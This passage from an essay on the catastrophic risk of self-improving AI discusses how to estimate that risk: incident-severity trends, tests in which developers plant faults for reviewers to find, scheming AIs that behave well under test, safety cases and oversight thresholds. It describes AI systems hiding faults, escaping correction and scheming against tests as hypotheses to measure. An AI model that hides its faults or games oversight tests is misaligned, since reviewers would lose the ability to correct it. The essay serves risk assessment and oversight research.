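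A trend in the severity of incidents would also help. Suppose that in one year, 100 AI incidents cause at least $1 million in damage, 20 cause at least $10 million and four cause at least $100 million. Each tenfold increase in damage makes incidents five times rarer. If that pattern continued, an incident causing at least $1 trillion in damage would happen about once in 156 years. If each further tenfold increase made incidents only three times rarer, it would happen about once in 20 years. A steady fall in this factor from five towards three would be worrying even if no incident had been terrible. But this extrapolation assumes that the largest disasters have the same causes as small ones, and they may not.

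Data from the middle of the range may come before long. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70 per cent. Both groups thought that, if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will come by 2035.

Controlled tests could show how often correction fails. A developer could plant known faults in an early system without telling the reviewers, then count how many they found before the system had built three successors. If the reviewers missed 12 of 30 faults, the observed failure rate would be 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval starting at about 23 per cent. The planted faults would have to resemble natural ones, and some should be in systems that try to hide them, because faults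 that are easy to see would make the failure rate look too low.

Evidence about the order in which an AI gains abilities would show whether there is a dangerous gap between power and judgement. Researchers could ask each version of the river AI to design an organism in a simulation, and to predict what happened when people released real species in the past, using cases withheld from its training. If the AI could design dangerous organisms several versions before its predictions became reliable, the researchers would have measured the gap.

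Finally, someone has to show how these faults could cause irreversible harm. An AI could drift, escape correction and make poor predictions without being able to kill many people. The fault tree that LessWrong readers in southern California began in 2010 suited this task, because building it would have required them to name each failure and explain how one led to another.

With all five kinds of evidence, a critic could calculate a lower limit on the risk. Suppose each generation has at least a 20 per cent chance of containing a dangerous fault, and reviewers have at least a 30 per cent chance of missing it. Suppose also that a system with a missed fault has at least a 10 per cent chance of having the means to cause irreversible mass death, and that a system with those means has at least a 20 per cent chance of using them to do so. The hazard is then at least 0.12 per cent per generation,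 and the risk over 35 generations is about 4 per cent. If each of the four figures were half as large, the risk would be about 0.26 per cent, which is below my minimum. This method still multiplies premises, but the first two figures would come from experiments instead of from what sounds reasonable. The last two would be harder to measure, since nobody can safely test whether an AI would cause mass death.

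Outsiders can't do most of this work yet. Sarma and colleagues found that the leading laboratories publish no systematic data on how much of their research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI's own ideas.

### What would count against it

An incident can be evidence of danger only if its absence would have been evidence of safety. In the middle row of the Bayesian example, an incident raised the estimate from 10 to 25 per cent. If no such incident had happened by the same date, the estimate should have fallen to about 1.6 per cent. Anyone who takes an AI's bad behaviour as evidence that it is dangerous, and its good behaviour as evidence that it is hiding something, should be able to say what a safe AI would do differently.

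For each gap she found in the general argument, Grace described in 2022 what the world might look like if that gap mattered. In one such world, some AI systems plan and forecast well as they try to maximize Walmart's profits, but they never invent ways to manipulate everybody's brains. In another, training never unexpectedly produces an agent with goals of its own. In a third, developers train a system to care about what a particular person cares about, and the system becomes hard to distinguish from that person.

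The path claim would become less likely if long chains of successors kept their cautious habits, or recovered them after researchers had deliberately removed them. It would also become less likely if reviewers found planted faults sooner as the systems grew more capable, or if the AI learned to predict the effects of its actions before it could do much damage. A fall in serious incidents per hour of AI work would also count against the claim, especially if the same kind of failure stopped recurring.

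Other evidence could count against the mechanism rather than the faults. An AI's abilities might level off well before it could cause a catastrophe. Or people might build detectors and vaccines good enough to stop any engineered plague. A faulty river AI could then still do harm, but it couldn't kill a third of humanity with a plague.

Scheming makes all of this harder, because a scheming AI would also behave well in tests. To rule out scheming, researchers would need tests that the AI can't recognise, or ways to examine its goals directly.

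### Safety cases and thresholds

Developers have to make decisions before anyone has all this evidence. According to *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI development move as quickly as confidence in safety allows. He thought mandatory safety standards could involve outside auditors, governments or international bodies.

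A developer could try to justify that confidence with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some countries already require one for nuclear plants. The developer needs to establish an upper limit on the risk, while a critic who argues that the chance of catastrophe is significant needs to establish a lower limit. If the best evidence puts the risk between 0.01 and 5 per cent, the developer hasn't shown that the system is safe, and the critic hasn't shown that the risk is significant either.

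Pachocki also described why a good safety case would be hard to write. He said that AI is largely grown, not designed in the traditional sense, so researchers may understand some of its parts without being able to explain how the whole behaves. If the AI is also improving itself, an argument about its twelfth version may not apply to its thirteenth. If outside review is as slow as METR's was in 2026, each safety case will be out of date before anyone has finished checking it. To avoid this, developers would have to wait for the review or write a case that covered a series of versions.

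A threshold is a simpler tool. It is an observable sign that people must respond to when they see it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, started a project on self-improvement with an initial grant of $875,000 because there were no agreed signals for when such behaviour should lead to closer monitoring. According to its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the project aims to identify thresholds and the steps that should follow. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* considers how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards.

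What the threshold measures matters a great deal. Anthropic has one based on speed. In a filing for its planned share sale, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), the company said it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The essay, written by an OpenAI employee, argues that the serious danger is narrower: letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. It warns that people may come to treat any use of AI in AI research as dangerous and end up banning progress in areas such as medicine.

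*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's concern that people will misuse models that accelerate AI progress, and that this will result in the unsafe creation or spread of other powerful models.

A threshold based on the speed of progress is a reasonable warning that people may have too little time to correct errors. But fast progress with careful review could be safer than slow progress without it, so a threshold for loss of human oversight would also be sensible. Neither threshold measures the probability of catastrophe, and crossing one wouldn't show that a self-improving AI would pass through catastrophe before it became stable.

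Regulators could use thresholds to decide when to demand a safety case. The river AI's makers might need no special permission while it adjusted filters and people designed its updates. The makers would have to present a safety case and let outsiders check it before any version designed its own successor or received a laboratory.
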